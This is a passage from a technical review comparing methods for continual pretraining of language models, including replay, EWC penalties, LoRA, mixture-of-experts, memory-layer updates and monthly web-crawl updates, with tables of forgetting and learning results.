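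More recent comparisons favour replay, most clearly the biography experiments by Wang and colleagues, at least when the replayed biographies were real. Marek and colleagues compared full training, LoRA and replay when fine-tuning language models on new data. LoRA learned less than full training and forgot more, while replay with a KL penalty forgot least. Ordinary next-token training on the replayed text was only slightly worse. These tests did not measure how well the models corrected outdated facts, but they show that LoRA does not always retain earlier knowledge as well as it did in the T5 benchmark.

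### Which rankings held

The comparisons that include all three families use different scores, so only the ranking within each row is meaningful. In every row, RecAdam is the regularisation method and Mix-Review is the rehearsal method. The last column gives the result for the best expansion method.

| Test | Score | Plain | Penalty | Replay | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, T5 | FUAR, lower is better | 1.08 | 0.84 | 1.74 | 0.28 |
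| Jang and colleagues, GPT-2 | FUAR, lower is better | 1.58 | 1.84 | 0 | 0.06 |
| *TemporalWiki*, December | Perplexity, lower is better | 378 | 379 | 319 | 354 |
| Wu and colleagues, smaller T5, no repetition | Exact match, higher is better | 15.1 | 14.0 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, larger T5, no repetition | Exact match, higher is better | 16.2 | 14.9 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| Seo and colleagues, Llama2-7B | Learned plus retained, higher is better | 93.2 | 89.3 | 87.9 | 112.4 |

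The most consistent result is that parameter penalties work poorly. RecAdam clearly beat plain training in only one of the six rows, though it also did so in the first three months of *TemporalWiki*. Online EWC brought no improvement on research papers.

Expansion beat plain training in five rows, but no single expansion method did so reliably. The second encoder scored best in the first test and did badly in the single-pass tests. The ranking of LoRA and K-Adapter changed repeatedly. The tests also compared several expansion methods with only one penalty and one form of replay, which gave expansion more chances to produce the best result. Freezing most of the old model usually improved retention but often reduced learning somewhat.

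Rehearsal did not always come last. Mix-Review came last in two rows and first in three, though one of those wins was by a tiny margin. The decaying share of old text it replays cannot fully explain its bad results, since the same method came first on GPT-2, and fixing the share does not by itself guarantee good results. None of the six tests combined a small, constant replay share from a large store of old text with full training and a moderate learning rate, so they provide little evidence about the form of rehearsal that would be cheapest for a developer.

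## Single changes of domain or language

Training on a single new domain or language is simpler to study than training on a year of news, because the new text seldom contradicts the old, so almost any loss of old skills is damage. Even so, controlled studies have reached different conclusions. In 2020, Arumae and colleagues found that EWC retained more than replay when they trained RoBERTa on biomedical articles. In 2025, Šliogeris and colleagues reported that EWC preserved Gemma2's English while the model learned Lithuanian, but they did not test replay. In 2026, Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting with replay, without testing EWC.

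### RoBERTa on biomedical articles

Arumae and colleagues trained the base version of RoBERTa for one pass over about 4 billion tokens of biomedical articles. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each updated model on each test task, which was the usual way to use a masked-token model. The generic tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical and answering questions about a passage. The biomedical ones included finding the names of chemicals and diseases.

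| Method | Average on seven generic tasks | Average on two biomedical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 88.30 | 74.1 |
| Plain continued training | 84.44 | 75.9 |
| Replay of a small sample | 86.04 | 77.3 |
| Training on all the old and new text | 86.15 | 75.5 |
| Lower learning rates in lower layers | 87.72 | 73.9 |
| EWC | 87.90 | 76.1 |

The last column leaves out a third biomedical task, on which four of the six models scored the same, probably because they gave the same answer to every yes-or-no question.

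EWC prevented 90 per cent of the fall in the generic average, and replay prevented 41 per cent. Replay had the best biomedical score, and EWC's was slightly above that of plain training. Lower learning rates in the lower layers protected the generic skills almost as well as EWC, but left the biomedical score below its starting point.

Both methods used the same 42,000 passages, or 0.1 per cent of the generic collection. EWC used them only once, to estimate the importances, and the resulting penalty then applied at every training step. Replay mixed them into the biomedical text in proportion to the sizes of the two datasets, so they made up only about half a per cent of the training data.

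The small share of old text can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on the entire generic collection alongside the biomedical articles scored only 86.15, even though old text made up about 82 per cent of that mixture. The team had kept RoBERTa's original training settings, which suit a model that starts from random parameters, and the high learning rate may have disturbed the model regardless of what it trained on. EWC and the layered learning rates both limit such disturbance directly.

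Arumae and colleagues also removed the importances from EWC, which leaves a plain L2 penalty. They concluded that the importances matter, because the biomedical scores were 3.68 per cent worse than with EWC. But this model's weights ended up very different from RoBERTa's, with a cosine similarity below 0.2. A penalty that pulls every weight back to its old value should have kept them similar, so the run may have failed.

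EWC also worked in a smaller test of the same kind. Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2022), in *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling*, trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on about 22,000 arithmetic problems for 50 passes. After fine-tuning, its score on grammatical judgement was 0.48 without the arithmetic training, 0.00 with that training alone and 0.42 when EWC was added. EWC did not impair the model's arithmetic. Sharma and colleagues did not compare EWC with replay or a lower learning rate.

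These successes depended on finding a suitable λ. For RoBERTa, values above 1 stopped nearly all the forgetting but left the model poor at biomedical tasks. Sharma and colleagues chose 10⁻⁸ for DistilBERT, while the useful values for Gemma2 started at about 100. A developer therefore can't copy λ from another study. A poor choice could make EWC look useless, which may be why Jin and colleagues, who also trained RoBERTa on research papers, got no benefit from their version of it.

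### The same experiment without fine-tuning

*CALM* (Arumae and Bhatia, 2020), an earlier version of the RoBERTa experiment, also measured each model's loss on held-out text before any fine-tuning. The table converts its perplexities to nats. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the scores are averages over five of them. The original model averaged 87.56 on these five. Replay in this version was a single pass over the 0.1 per cent sample at the end of the update.

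| Method | GLUE score after fine-tuning | Rise in generic loss | Fall in biomedical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain continued training | 83.00 | 1.40 | 0.46 |
| Replay of a small sample | 83.76 | 1.17 | 0.41 |
| Training on all the old and new text | 84.89 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| EWC | 86.27 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Lower learning rates in lower layers | 87.55 | 0.74 | 0.33 |

EWC looks much weaker by this measure, preventing only 29 per cent of the rise in loss, compared with 72 per cent of the fall in the GLUE score. When the models were compared after fine-tuning, EWC did better than training on all the text, but it forgot more when they were scored directly.

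Fine-tuning gives a model thousands of labelled examples, which it can use to rebuild a skill from features that survived the update. People use today's text generators without this fine-tuning, so the direct loss is the more relevant score for these models, and it gives little reason to prefer EWC to rehearsal.

The direct scores also have a weakness. RoBERTa had probably seen many of the "held-out" generic documents during its original training, so its loss on them started unusually low. Part of the rise may come from forgetting particular passages, which would also help explain why the loss rose even when the model trained on all the old text.

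### Gemma2 learns Lithuanian

The Lithuanian study is better evidence for EWC in this respect, because Šliogeris and colleagues scored their models directly. They trained the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-2B on a tenth of the Lithuanian text in CulturaX, a multilingual web collection. They repeated the run with six values of λ and tested every model on seven benchmarks, in English and Lithuanian.

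| λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Accuracy dropped sharply, often below the original model's |
| 10² to 10³ | Accuracy improved in both languages, but mathematical ability was not yet safe |
| 10⁶ to 10⁹ | Mathematical ability recovered, and English perplexity moved closer to the original |
| 10¹² | The model hardly changed |

EWC reduced forgetting on all seven English benchmarks and improved accuracy on five of the Lithuanian ones. It may have raised the Lithuanian scores without teaching the model more Lithuanian. Plain training on web pages may have damaged the model's ability to answer benchmark questions in any language, and EWC may have preserved that ability. The team measured fluency by the perplexity of Gemma2's answers under a separate Lithuanian model. Perplexity was low at penalty strengths below 10⁹ and tended to rise with stronger penalties, as expected if the penalties held back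 learning. However, dull or repetitive answers can also have low perplexity.

The parameter importances came from MMLU, which was also one of the seven benchmarks. EWC therefore protected the parameters the model used to answer some of the test questions, so the MMLU result is weak evidence about forgetting in general. The overlap can't explain all of the benefit, since the penalty also preserved accuracy on school mathematics problems and English perplexity on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Preserving mathematics required a much larger λ than preserving the other skills.

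The most serious gap is that Šliogeris and colleagues tested only EWC, and they acknowledge that their results need comparison with other methods. They used a learning rate of 0.0002 with only two passages per GPU in each batch, which could by itself have caused much of the forgetting. A lower rate, or some English text in the training data, might have worked as well as EWC.

The RoBERTa and Gemma2 tests also mostly measure broad skills, such as grammar, reading and reasoning. EWC should protect these better than it protects rare facts, so its success on these tests is compatible with its failure on Wang and colleagues' invented biographies.

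### Replay with a much larger weight

Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model from scratch on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, so they knew exactly what the old data was. They then trained it for several passes over 10 million tokens of mathematical text, until the loss on held-out mathematical text began to rise.

In this comparison, replay with a KL penalty caused the least forgetting, followed closely by next-token replay. With plain training, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot much of the old text. With the KL penalty, replaying text generated by the model worked about as well as replaying text from the original corpus.

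Marek and colleagues multiplied the loss on old text by 10, which for the next-token loss gives the same average gradient as a mixed batch containing 91 per cent old text. The half per cent in the RoBERTa experiment corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.005, some 2,000 times smaller. The two results are therefore consistent with replay helping more when it is weighted more heavily.

Marek and colleagues judged generated text by the average loss on general text, which helps explain why its success seems at odds with the biography experiments, where generated replay closed only about three fifths of the gap between plain training and replay of real biographies. A model's samples reproduce its common patterns well but seldom include a fact that appears once in a million documents. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can rehearse general prediction without its old corpus, but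 much weaker evidence that it can rehearse every fact.

LoRA learned less mathematics than full training and forgot more. All the methods used a learning rate of 0.00001, which may have been too low for LoRA, since it usually needs a higher rate than full training. A low rate could explain the poor learning but not the extra forgetting.

### Spare capacity

Strong replay works only if the model has the capacity to store both old and new data. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, their 6-million-parameter models could hold only 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

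To test the limit, they pretrained models of this size on different amounts of English, and models of different sizes until all reached the same English loss. They then trained each model on Spanish with KL penalties of various strengths, stopping when it reached a target loss or had made 100 passes over the data. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a great deal of English. Strengthening the penalty reduced forgetting, but the small and heavily trained models then never reached the target. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started with the same English loss.

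In a further experiment, on mathematics, Marek and colleagues expressed forgetting as lost pretraining. A score of 90 per cent means the updated model predicts old text as well as one pretrained on 10 per cent fewer tokens. Larger models scored better without replay, but replay in the form of a KL penalty on real old text improved the scores much more than increasing model size did.

It is unclear how close practical models are to this limit. Llama 3.2's 1-billion-parameter model was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, more than 7,000 per parameter, yet in the Verilog test it learned the new language with almost no forgetting under a KL penalty. The number of tokens per parameter is only a proxy for how full a model is, and a narrow programming dataset may need little room. A large new corpus or a second human language would be a harder test.

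### Learning rates before and during the update

The learning rate used in pretraining also affects forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models at different rates until each reached a loss of 3.2 nats on English, then trained them to the same loss on Spanish. Models pretrained at a high rate forgot less English. One possible reason is that high rates lead to flatter minima. A developer who downloads a pretrained model can't choose this rate.

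Lowering the learning rate during the update also reduced forgetting, both with and without replay, but beyond a certain point it only slowed training. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate and reach the same Spanish loss much faster, without the severe forgetting that such a rate usually causes. For this test they put English and Spanish in the same batch and used the ordinary next-token loss, which is the simplest way to implement replay. Replay adds computation to every step, but it can reduce the update's total computation by requiring fewer steps.

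Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, show how little a high learning rate can gain without such protection. They trained a LoRA module for GPT-2 Large on about 200,000 tokens of medical abstracts. At a rate of 0.001, perplexity fell by 7.4 per cent on medical text and rose by 1.1 per cent on Wikipedia. At ten times that rate, medical perplexity fell by 7.7 per cent, but Wikipedia perplexity rose by 10.4 per cent. A study that compared methods only at the higher rate would make plain training look much worse than it does at the lower one.

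### When the old text comes from somewhere else

The source of the old data matters most when a developer doesn't have the original corpus. Marek and colleagues' Verilog test used about 200,000 examples of code paired with descriptions. Next-token replay of OLMo 3's text made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct forget more than no replay did, but a KL penalty on the same text worked as well as one on text that Llama had generated.

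Instruction tuning may have contributed to the problem, in addition to the need to learn a second new distribution. Llama had learned to answer questions after its pretraining, and next-token training on raw documents could have pulled it back towards continuing documents. The KL penalty would not do this, because its target is the instruction-tuned model's own predictions. If this is right, next-token replay might be risky for an instruction-tuned Llama even with its real pretraining corpus.

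EWC also seems fairly tolerant of an imperfect sample. Arumae and colleagues chose their 42,000 passages in four ways, including at random and by the size of their gradients. Across the four samples, the average over GLUE and a question-answering task ranged only from 87.28 to 87.61 with EWC, and from 84.82 to 85.53 with replay. Exam questions were enough to preserve several of Gemma2's other skills. EWC and the KL penalty both use the old model as their reference, and the sample only determines where they measure departures from it, whereas next-token replay trains the model on the sample itself.

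This gives penalties an advantage for developers who use open-weight models. However, none of these studies compared EWC with a KL penalty on generated text, which also needs no old corpus and measures changes in the predictions directly, so they don't show that the penalty should be EWC.

### A second domain

A regularisation penalty may also look more effective after one update than it would after several. Arumae and colleagues then trained their biomedical models for five passes over 659 million tokens of clinical notes, and again fine-tuned them before testing.

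| Method | Generic | Biomedical | Clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.30 | 74.69 | 82.03 |
| Plain continued training | 82.98 | 76.53 | 84.79 |
| Replay | 84.51 | 75.85 | 84.20 |
| Lower learning rates in lower layers | 87.47 | 74.33 | 83.26 |
| EWC | 86.99 | 75.04 | 83.47 |

After the first update, EWC had seemed to improve retention without reducing learning. After the second, it still retained far more of the generic skills than replay did, but it achieved only about half the clinical improvement of plain training, whereas replay achieved about four-fifths. Two updates are very few compared with the 113 that follow the first month in Li and colleagues' web stream.

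### Recent tests of penalties

Later work has tended to find the same trade-off. On a sequence of eight domains, Yao and colleagues added an L2 penalty to LoRA to keep its parameters near their previous values. They found that stronger penalties reduced both forgetting and learning. They also report that their own method, which only rescales a frozen model's activations, beat EWC on the combination of learning and forgetting and retained as much as LoRA with replay. This suggests that replay also retained more than EWC did, though each domain had only about 200,000 tokens of text, far less than a normal continual-pretraining run.

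Other researchers have kept EWC's importances but dropped its penalty. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates (2025)* uses about 500 samples of old data to find the parameters that matter most to a model's existing abilities, then freezes them before training on a new language. This is like EWC with λ set to infinity for the frozen parameters and to zero for the rest.

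In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use Fisher information to choose the new text. For each medical document, they compute how strongly its gradient would move important and unimportant parameters, then use both measures to select a varied set of documents. TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, learned more and forgot less when trained on 1 billion selected tokens than when trained with a replay method on 10 billion tokens. The quality and quantity of the medical text also differed between the two methods, so the comparison does not show that Fisher information protects old skills better than replay. A fairer test would add replay to the selected documents, since the two methods can be combined.

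Penalties are now marginal in the field. In their survey, Chen and colleagues sort methods for continual pretraining into rehearsal, data augmentation, process optimisation and architectural changes, with no separate category for regularisation. They describe rehearsal as widely used and often still effective, including for new languages, where developers commonly mix text in the new language with some of the original training data.

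## Tests of added and partly frozen parameters

In the T5 benchmark, the expansion methods both added weights and froze the encoder, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to their good results. Experiments on decoder-only models make these effects easier to separate. They also show how much of a method's good retention comes from the model learning less, which matters most for LoRA.

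### LoRA on code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full training on Llama-2-7B. They trained separate models on Python code and on mathematical web pages, using up to 20 billion tokens of each. They applied LoRA to every matrix in the transformer blocks, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They measured acquisition on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and retention by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

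After 20 billion tokens of code, LoRA had learned less and forgotten less than full training. It is fairer to compare LoRA's best result with a shorter run of full training that had learned about as much. All scores are percentages.

| New text | Method | Tokens | New skill | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Full training | 4 billion | 21.8 | 59.9 |
| Code | LoRA, rank 256 | 20 billion | 22.4 | 61.7 |
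| Code | Full training | 20 billion | 26.3 | 54.5 |
| Mathematics | Full training | 4 billion | 22.4 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | LoRA, rank 256 | 16 billion | 20.3 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics | Full training | 20 billion | 29.3 | 61.8 |

On code, LoRA's advantage in retention over full training shrinks from 7.2 points to 1.8 when the two methods have learned the same amount, and LoRA needed five times as much text to learn that amount. About three quarters of its apparent advantage therefore came from learning less. LoRA had no advantage on mathematics, where full training on 4 billion tokens learned more than LoRA did at any point and forgot less. At rank 16, LoRA barely learned any mathematics. After 20 billion tokens it scored 15.8 per cent on GSM8K, against 14.5 for the original model.

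Biderman and colleagues also examined how full training had changed the weights. After only 250 million tokens of code, a good approximation of the change required a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA typically uses, and the required rank grew with more data. They point out that a good low-rank solution might still exist, even though full training doesn't find it.

### Full training at a lower learning rate

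Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00001 in the code experiment, although Biderman and colleagues found in tests on instruction data that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate of full training. LoRA might have learned more code at a higher rate, and full training might have forgotten less at a lower one.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, used LoRA and full training at a range of learning rates and recorded what each checkpoint learned and forgot. With GPT-2, every LoRA checkpoint was matched by a full-training checkpoint that forgot less and learned at least as much. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off, so restricting the rank seems to have hurt LoRA's performance. Full training also had the better trade-off when they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics. When they compared the methods only at the learning rates that gave the best learning,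 they reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA forgets less.

Full training had this advantage only when it used the same optimiser as the original pretraining. Llama 2's developers used AdamW, a variant of Adam, whereas Biderman and colleagues used Lion, which may have made full training look worse. Liu and colleagues trained on instructions and answers rather than raw text, so their result may not fully apply to continual pretraining. But it agrees with the previous section's test on mathematical text, in which LoRA learned less than full training and forgot more.

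LoRA usually leaves some matrices untouched, such as the input and output embeddings, so freezing those might explain part of its behaviour. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) tested this by training only the matrices that LoRA modifies, without restricting the rank. The result closely followed full training, so LoRA's difference from full training came from the rank restriction rather than from which matrices were frozen. For German on Qwen2.5, full training also behaved like LoRA at a learning rate about eight times higher. The experiment measured how fine-tuning shifts a model's behaviour and did not measure forgetting.

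*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) again found that lower learning rates preserved more of a model's original abilities, this time in four models with 1 billion parameters each. Comparing LoRA ranks at a single learning rate can also be misleading. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that the best learning rate either stays about the same across ranks or falls in inverse proportion to the rank, depending on the initialisation and scaling factor.

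LoRA alone does not fully prevent forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a LoRA model's score on a mathematics benchmark peaked after about 12 passes over the training data, by which time the model had lost around 5.5 points on its old abilities. Adding a regularisation penalty reduced the forgetting and improved the score on the new task.

### How much a LoRA module can hold

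Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compares LoRA with full training on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate each time. At high ranks, LoRA's loss on the new data fell as quickly as with full training. At lower ranks, it followed the same curve at first and then fell more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner the lower the rank. The company attributes the slowdown to the LoRA module running out of capacity.

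Thinking Machines Lab also found that LoRA did worse when applied only to the attention matrices than when applied to the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of trainable parameters. The lab measured learning but not forgetting, and used instruction and reasoning datasets, which are usually much smaller than a pretraining corpus.

A rough calculation shows why corpus size matters. At rank 256, a LoRA module applied to all the layers of Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter model has 0.70 billion parameters. If each can store 2 to 4 bits, as the estimates in the previous section suggest, the module can hold 1.4 to 2.8 billion bits, or about 0.1 bits per token for 20 billion tokens of new text. Much of any corpus repeats information the model already stores, so this might be enough for a familiar domain, but it is less likely to be enough for a new language.

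### Mixture-of-experts models and their routers

A mixture-of-experts model has far more parameters than it uses for any one token, which might leave more room for new knowledge. But its router could make forgetting worse if training on new text changes which experts receive the old text.

Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, tested this with four such models, each with 2 billion parameters, of which about 500 million were active for any token. They compared them with a dense model of similar active size. They trained all the models on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then on 200 billion tokens of either German with 40 per cent replay or code with 30 per cent replay. The replayed text counted towards the 200 billion tokens. They also retrained the dense model and the strongest mixture-of-experts model from scratch on the old and new data together,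 which took three times as much computation as the update. The table gives average accuracy on English benchmarks.

| Model | After German update | Retrained with German | After code update | Retrained with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 48.2 | 48.4 | 49.2 | 49.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 53.6 | 53.9 | 53.7 | 54.8 |

The mixture-of-experts model's extra capacity made it better than the dense model throughout, but continual pretraining brought it no closer to full retraining than it brought the dense model. After the code update, the mixture-of-experts model's gap to full retraining was slightly larger than the dense model's.

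The load on the experts remained reasonably balanced after the updates, even without replay. Thérien and colleagues assessed this by measuring the largest share of tokens that any one expert received in each layer. In the models with 31 experts, the router chose three for each token, so a perfectly even division would give each expert 9.7 per cent of the tokens. These experiments added no experts and froze no parameters, so they test the effect of a sparse architecture rather than of parameter expansion.

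Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, compared a mixture-of-experts model with 500 million active parameters, a new design called NESTOR that also routes tokens among separate sets of attention weights, and a dense model with 1 billion parameters. All three had similar losses after pretraining. They then trained separate copies on 500 million tokens each of books, mathematics, code and German, freezing the routers but continuing to train the experts.

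In this comparison, the models learned nearly the same amount from the new text, with average gains within 1 per cent of one another. Without replay, the dense model forgot 21 per cent more than the mixture-of-experts model, and NESTOR forgot 3 per cent less. The sparse models therefore had a modest advantage, though the frozen router and the spare experts could each have contributed to it.

Replay had a much larger effect. With the total budget still fixed at 500 million tokens, replacing a quarter of the new text with old text reduced forgetting by about 70 per cent in all three models and reduced the gain on new text by about 6 per cent. By these figures, the dense model with replay forgot about a third as much as the mixture-of-experts model without it.

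### New experts and new blocks

Other designs add experts for each new domain. In DEMix (2021), every block has a separate feed-forward network for each domain, and a document trains only the network that matches its domain label. A developer can add a network for a new domain and train it while the rest of the model stays frozen. Lifelong-MoE (2023) adds experts for each new data distribution and freezes the old ones. It also penalises changes to the model's outputs, as LwF does, which suggests that freezing the old experts is not enough to keep the old outputs the same.

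*LEGO*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also combines expansion with regularisation. It trains the router to favour the new experts for text from the new domain, and keeps the old experts' weights close to their earlier values. It reports a consistently better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Because the method combines these changes, a good overall result cannot show how much the extra capacity contributed.

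The same uncertainty applies to *LLaMA Pro*. Its duplicated blocks were trained on four times as much text as Biderman and colleagues used in their longest runs, and general benchmark scores changed little. The blocks would explain this stability only if the original model forgot more after full training on the same text, at a learning rate chosen so that it learned as much new material.

### Updating a few memory slots

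A memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer with a large table of trainable vectors, or slots. For each token, the model computes a query, finds the slots whose keys match it best and combines their values. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model of about 1.3 billion parameters with one memory layer of a million slots, each containing 1,024 numbers. During an update, they froze everything except a few slots.

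They chose the slots with TF-IDF, a score from document retrieval that favours words common in one document but rare elsewhere. A slot's score for a batch of new text is its share of all the slot accesses in that batch, multiplied by

log[(|B| + 1) / (n + 1)]

where |B| is the number of background batches of pretraining text and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that all of them use has a logarithm of zero, so training leaves it alone. A slot that none of them use has a logarithm of 6.9. The background batches serve much the same purpose as the old text that EWC uses to estimate importance, but the result decides which parameters can change at all.

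In the first test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, from batches of paraphrases. Sparse memory updates trained 500 slots at each step, or 0.05 per cent of the memory. The model's score on Natural Questions, a separate set of questions, fell by 89 per cent with full training, 71 per cent with LoRA and 11 per cent with sparse updates, although it learned the new facts about equally well with all three. In a second test, on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, the model again learned as much with sparse updates as with the other methods, and forgot much less.

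Lin and colleagues also tested the effect of having a memory separately from the effect of restricting the update. The memory provided a place to store new facts, but freezing the slots that mattered to old text was what protected against forgetting. Training the whole memory model caused severe forgetting. Updating every slot that a batch used caused more forgetting than updating only the selected ones, and made little difference to learning. Choosing slots by how often the new text used them, without considering the pretraining text, also increased forgetting.

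The choice of optimiser exaggerated the difference between methods, because the sparse updates used plain gradient descent and the others used AdamW. When LoRA also used plain gradient descent, one run raised the trivia score from 0.36 to 0.58 while its Natural Questions score fell 36 per cent, from 0.14 to 0.09. That run learned less than the sparse updates, which scored above 0.7. Sparse updates still forgot less when every method used AdamW, so the optimiser doesn't explain their whole advantage.

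Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them after pretraining and again reports rapid learning with little forgetting on trivia questions. It also tests choosing memory slots by KL divergence, which improved retention when the new data gave only a weak signal.

### Growth, missing labels and the cost of use

If a developer keeps a separate module for every update, the model grows without limit. Twelve monthly LoRA modules at rank 256 would add 8.4 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, more than doubling its size. At rank 16 they would add only about 0.5 billion, but Biderman and colleagues' results suggest that modules this small learn little from a large corpus. Merging the modules stops the growth, but the developer can then no longer switch them off for old text.

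A memory layer has a fixed size, so it doesn't grow as facts are added, but it could eventually fill up. If every fact changed a different set of 500 slots, 2,000 facts would use the whole memory. Facts can share slots, though, and Lin and colleagues found that some facts needed only 25 slots. But a month of web pages contains far more than 2,000 facts, and they tested only 1,000.

Choosing a module without a label is harder than storing it. Thinking Machines Lab points out that one server can hold many LoRA modules and apply different ones to different requests in the same batch. This makes separate modules practical to run, but each request still has to be matched to a module. DEMix estimates the domain from how well each expert predicts the text so far, and weights the experts accordingly. This works for differences in subject or style, but not for undated questions such as the one about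 Ronaldo's club.

Memory layers look up slots by content, so they need no label. If a question about Ronaldo retrieves the same slots before and after his transfer, an update could replace the old answer instead of leaving it in a frozen module. Lin and colleagues did not test facts that change, so this is only a possible advantage.

Added modules can also slow the model down. Chen and colleagues' survey describes the delay from architecture-based methods as small, and says regularisation and rehearsal add none because they leave the finished model the same size. A memory layer may reduce computation. Lin and colleagues count 32,768 active parameters in theirs, compared with 50 million in the feed-forward layer it replaced. LoRA saves memory during training but not necessarily time. Biderman and colleagues found that standard implementations tended to run more slowly than full training at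 the same batch size.

### How far the tests reach

| Test | Model size | Training data in one run | Replay at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | 7 billion | Up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematics | No |
| Thérien and colleagues | 2 billion, 500 million active | 200 billion tokens, including replay | Yes |
| Chu and colleagues | 500 million active, or 1 billion dense | 500 million tokens of one domain | Yes |
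| Lin and colleagues | About 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts or 1,824 passages | No |

Each of the first three tests updated a general model only once, for one new domain or language, so none of them shows what happens when a second or later module is added. Lin and colleagues' stream had many steps but very little text. With 64 sequences of 64 tokens in each batch, 1,000 facts amount to about 4 million tokens, including paraphrases and padding.

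The tests also do not directly compare expansion with rehearsal. Thérien et al. and Chu et al. tested replay within a fixed budget but added no parameters for the new data. Biderman et al. and Lin et al. froze most of the old model but did not compare this with training the whole model on a mixture of new and old text.

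## Long streams at pretraining scale

A developer who updates a model every month makes more than a hundred updates in ten years, and damage too slight to notice after one update could add up. Two projects tested sequences of updates on far more text than the experiments on news and facts used. Li and colleagues updated models on web pages in order of release, and Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to five languages in turn. Neither team tested parameter expansion, so the evidence on that family comes from smaller experiments.

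### 114 months of web pages

Li and colleagues first trained each model on 110 billion tokens from the May 2013 release of Common Crawl, then updated it on each of the 113 later releases in order. A total budget of 440 billion tokens left about 2.9 billion for each update, and a total of 220 billion left about 1 billion. They used both budgets for models with 3 billion parameters and only the smaller one for models with 1 billion.

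To judge the updates, they also trained a reference model from scratch on equal amounts of text from every release up to July 2024. Let E(i, j) be the loss of the model updated through month i on held-out pages from month j, and let E*(j) be the reference model's loss on the same pages. The measure is the excess loss:

R(i, j) = E(i, j) − E*(j)

Pages from some months are harder to predict than pages from others, and subtracting the reference model's loss removes most of that difference. If an updated model has a loss of 2.60 nats on pages from 2015 and the reference model has a loss of 2.52, the excess loss is 0.08. The average excess loss over months before the latest update measures retention, and the excess loss on the current month measures acquisition. The average over later months measures how badly the model predicts text it has not yet been trained on. Li and colleagues scored 12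 versions of each model, spaced about a year apart.

A positive excess loss on an old month can mean that the model never learned that month well, so the differences between methods are more informative than the values. The table gives the excess losses of the 3-billion-parameter models on the larger budget.

| Method | Older months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain continued training | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
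| Plain, with a decaying peak learning rate | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| LwF | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, with a decaying peak learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal shares for all months so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

With a decaying peak, each month's learning-rate cycle starts at a lower rate than the previous month's. With half replay, half of every update is text drawn equally from all earlier months. With equal shares, the newest month gets the same share of each update as every earlier month, which is less than 1 per cent in the final update. The number of tokens per update is fixed, so replayed text replaces new text.

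Plain training's loss on older months was 0.082 nats higher than the reference model's, which makes its perplexity about 8.5 per cent higher. Half replay removed 91 per cent of that excess loss and raised the loss on the current month by 0.018. EWC removed only a third of the excess and raised the current month's loss by 0.022, and it also did worse than half replay on future text. These differences are small, but chance is unlikely to explain them because three repetitions of the plain run gave almost identical losses.

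A larger training budget worsened retention under plain training, which uses only new text, but improved it under half replay, which mixes in old text. The excess on older months rose from 0.072 to 0.082 with plain training and fell from 0.024 to 0.007 with half replay.

Model size mattered much less. On the smaller budget, the 1-billion-parameter model's excess on older months, relative to a reference model of the same size, was 0.079 with plain training, 0.067 with EWC and 0.028 with half replay. For the larger model, the figures were 0.072, 0.061 and 0.024.

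### EWC against a lower learning rate

EWC reduced forgetting, but a lower learning rate had almost the same effect. On the smaller budget, EWC had an excess loss of 0.061 on older months and 0.032 on the current one, compared with 0.062 and 0.034 for plain training at half the usual peak rate. On the larger budget, training with a decaying peak rate retained nearly as much as EWC and learned the current month better. Estimating which parameters matter therefore helped very little beyond limiting parameter changes in general, and EWC took about 30 per cent longer to run in this implementation.

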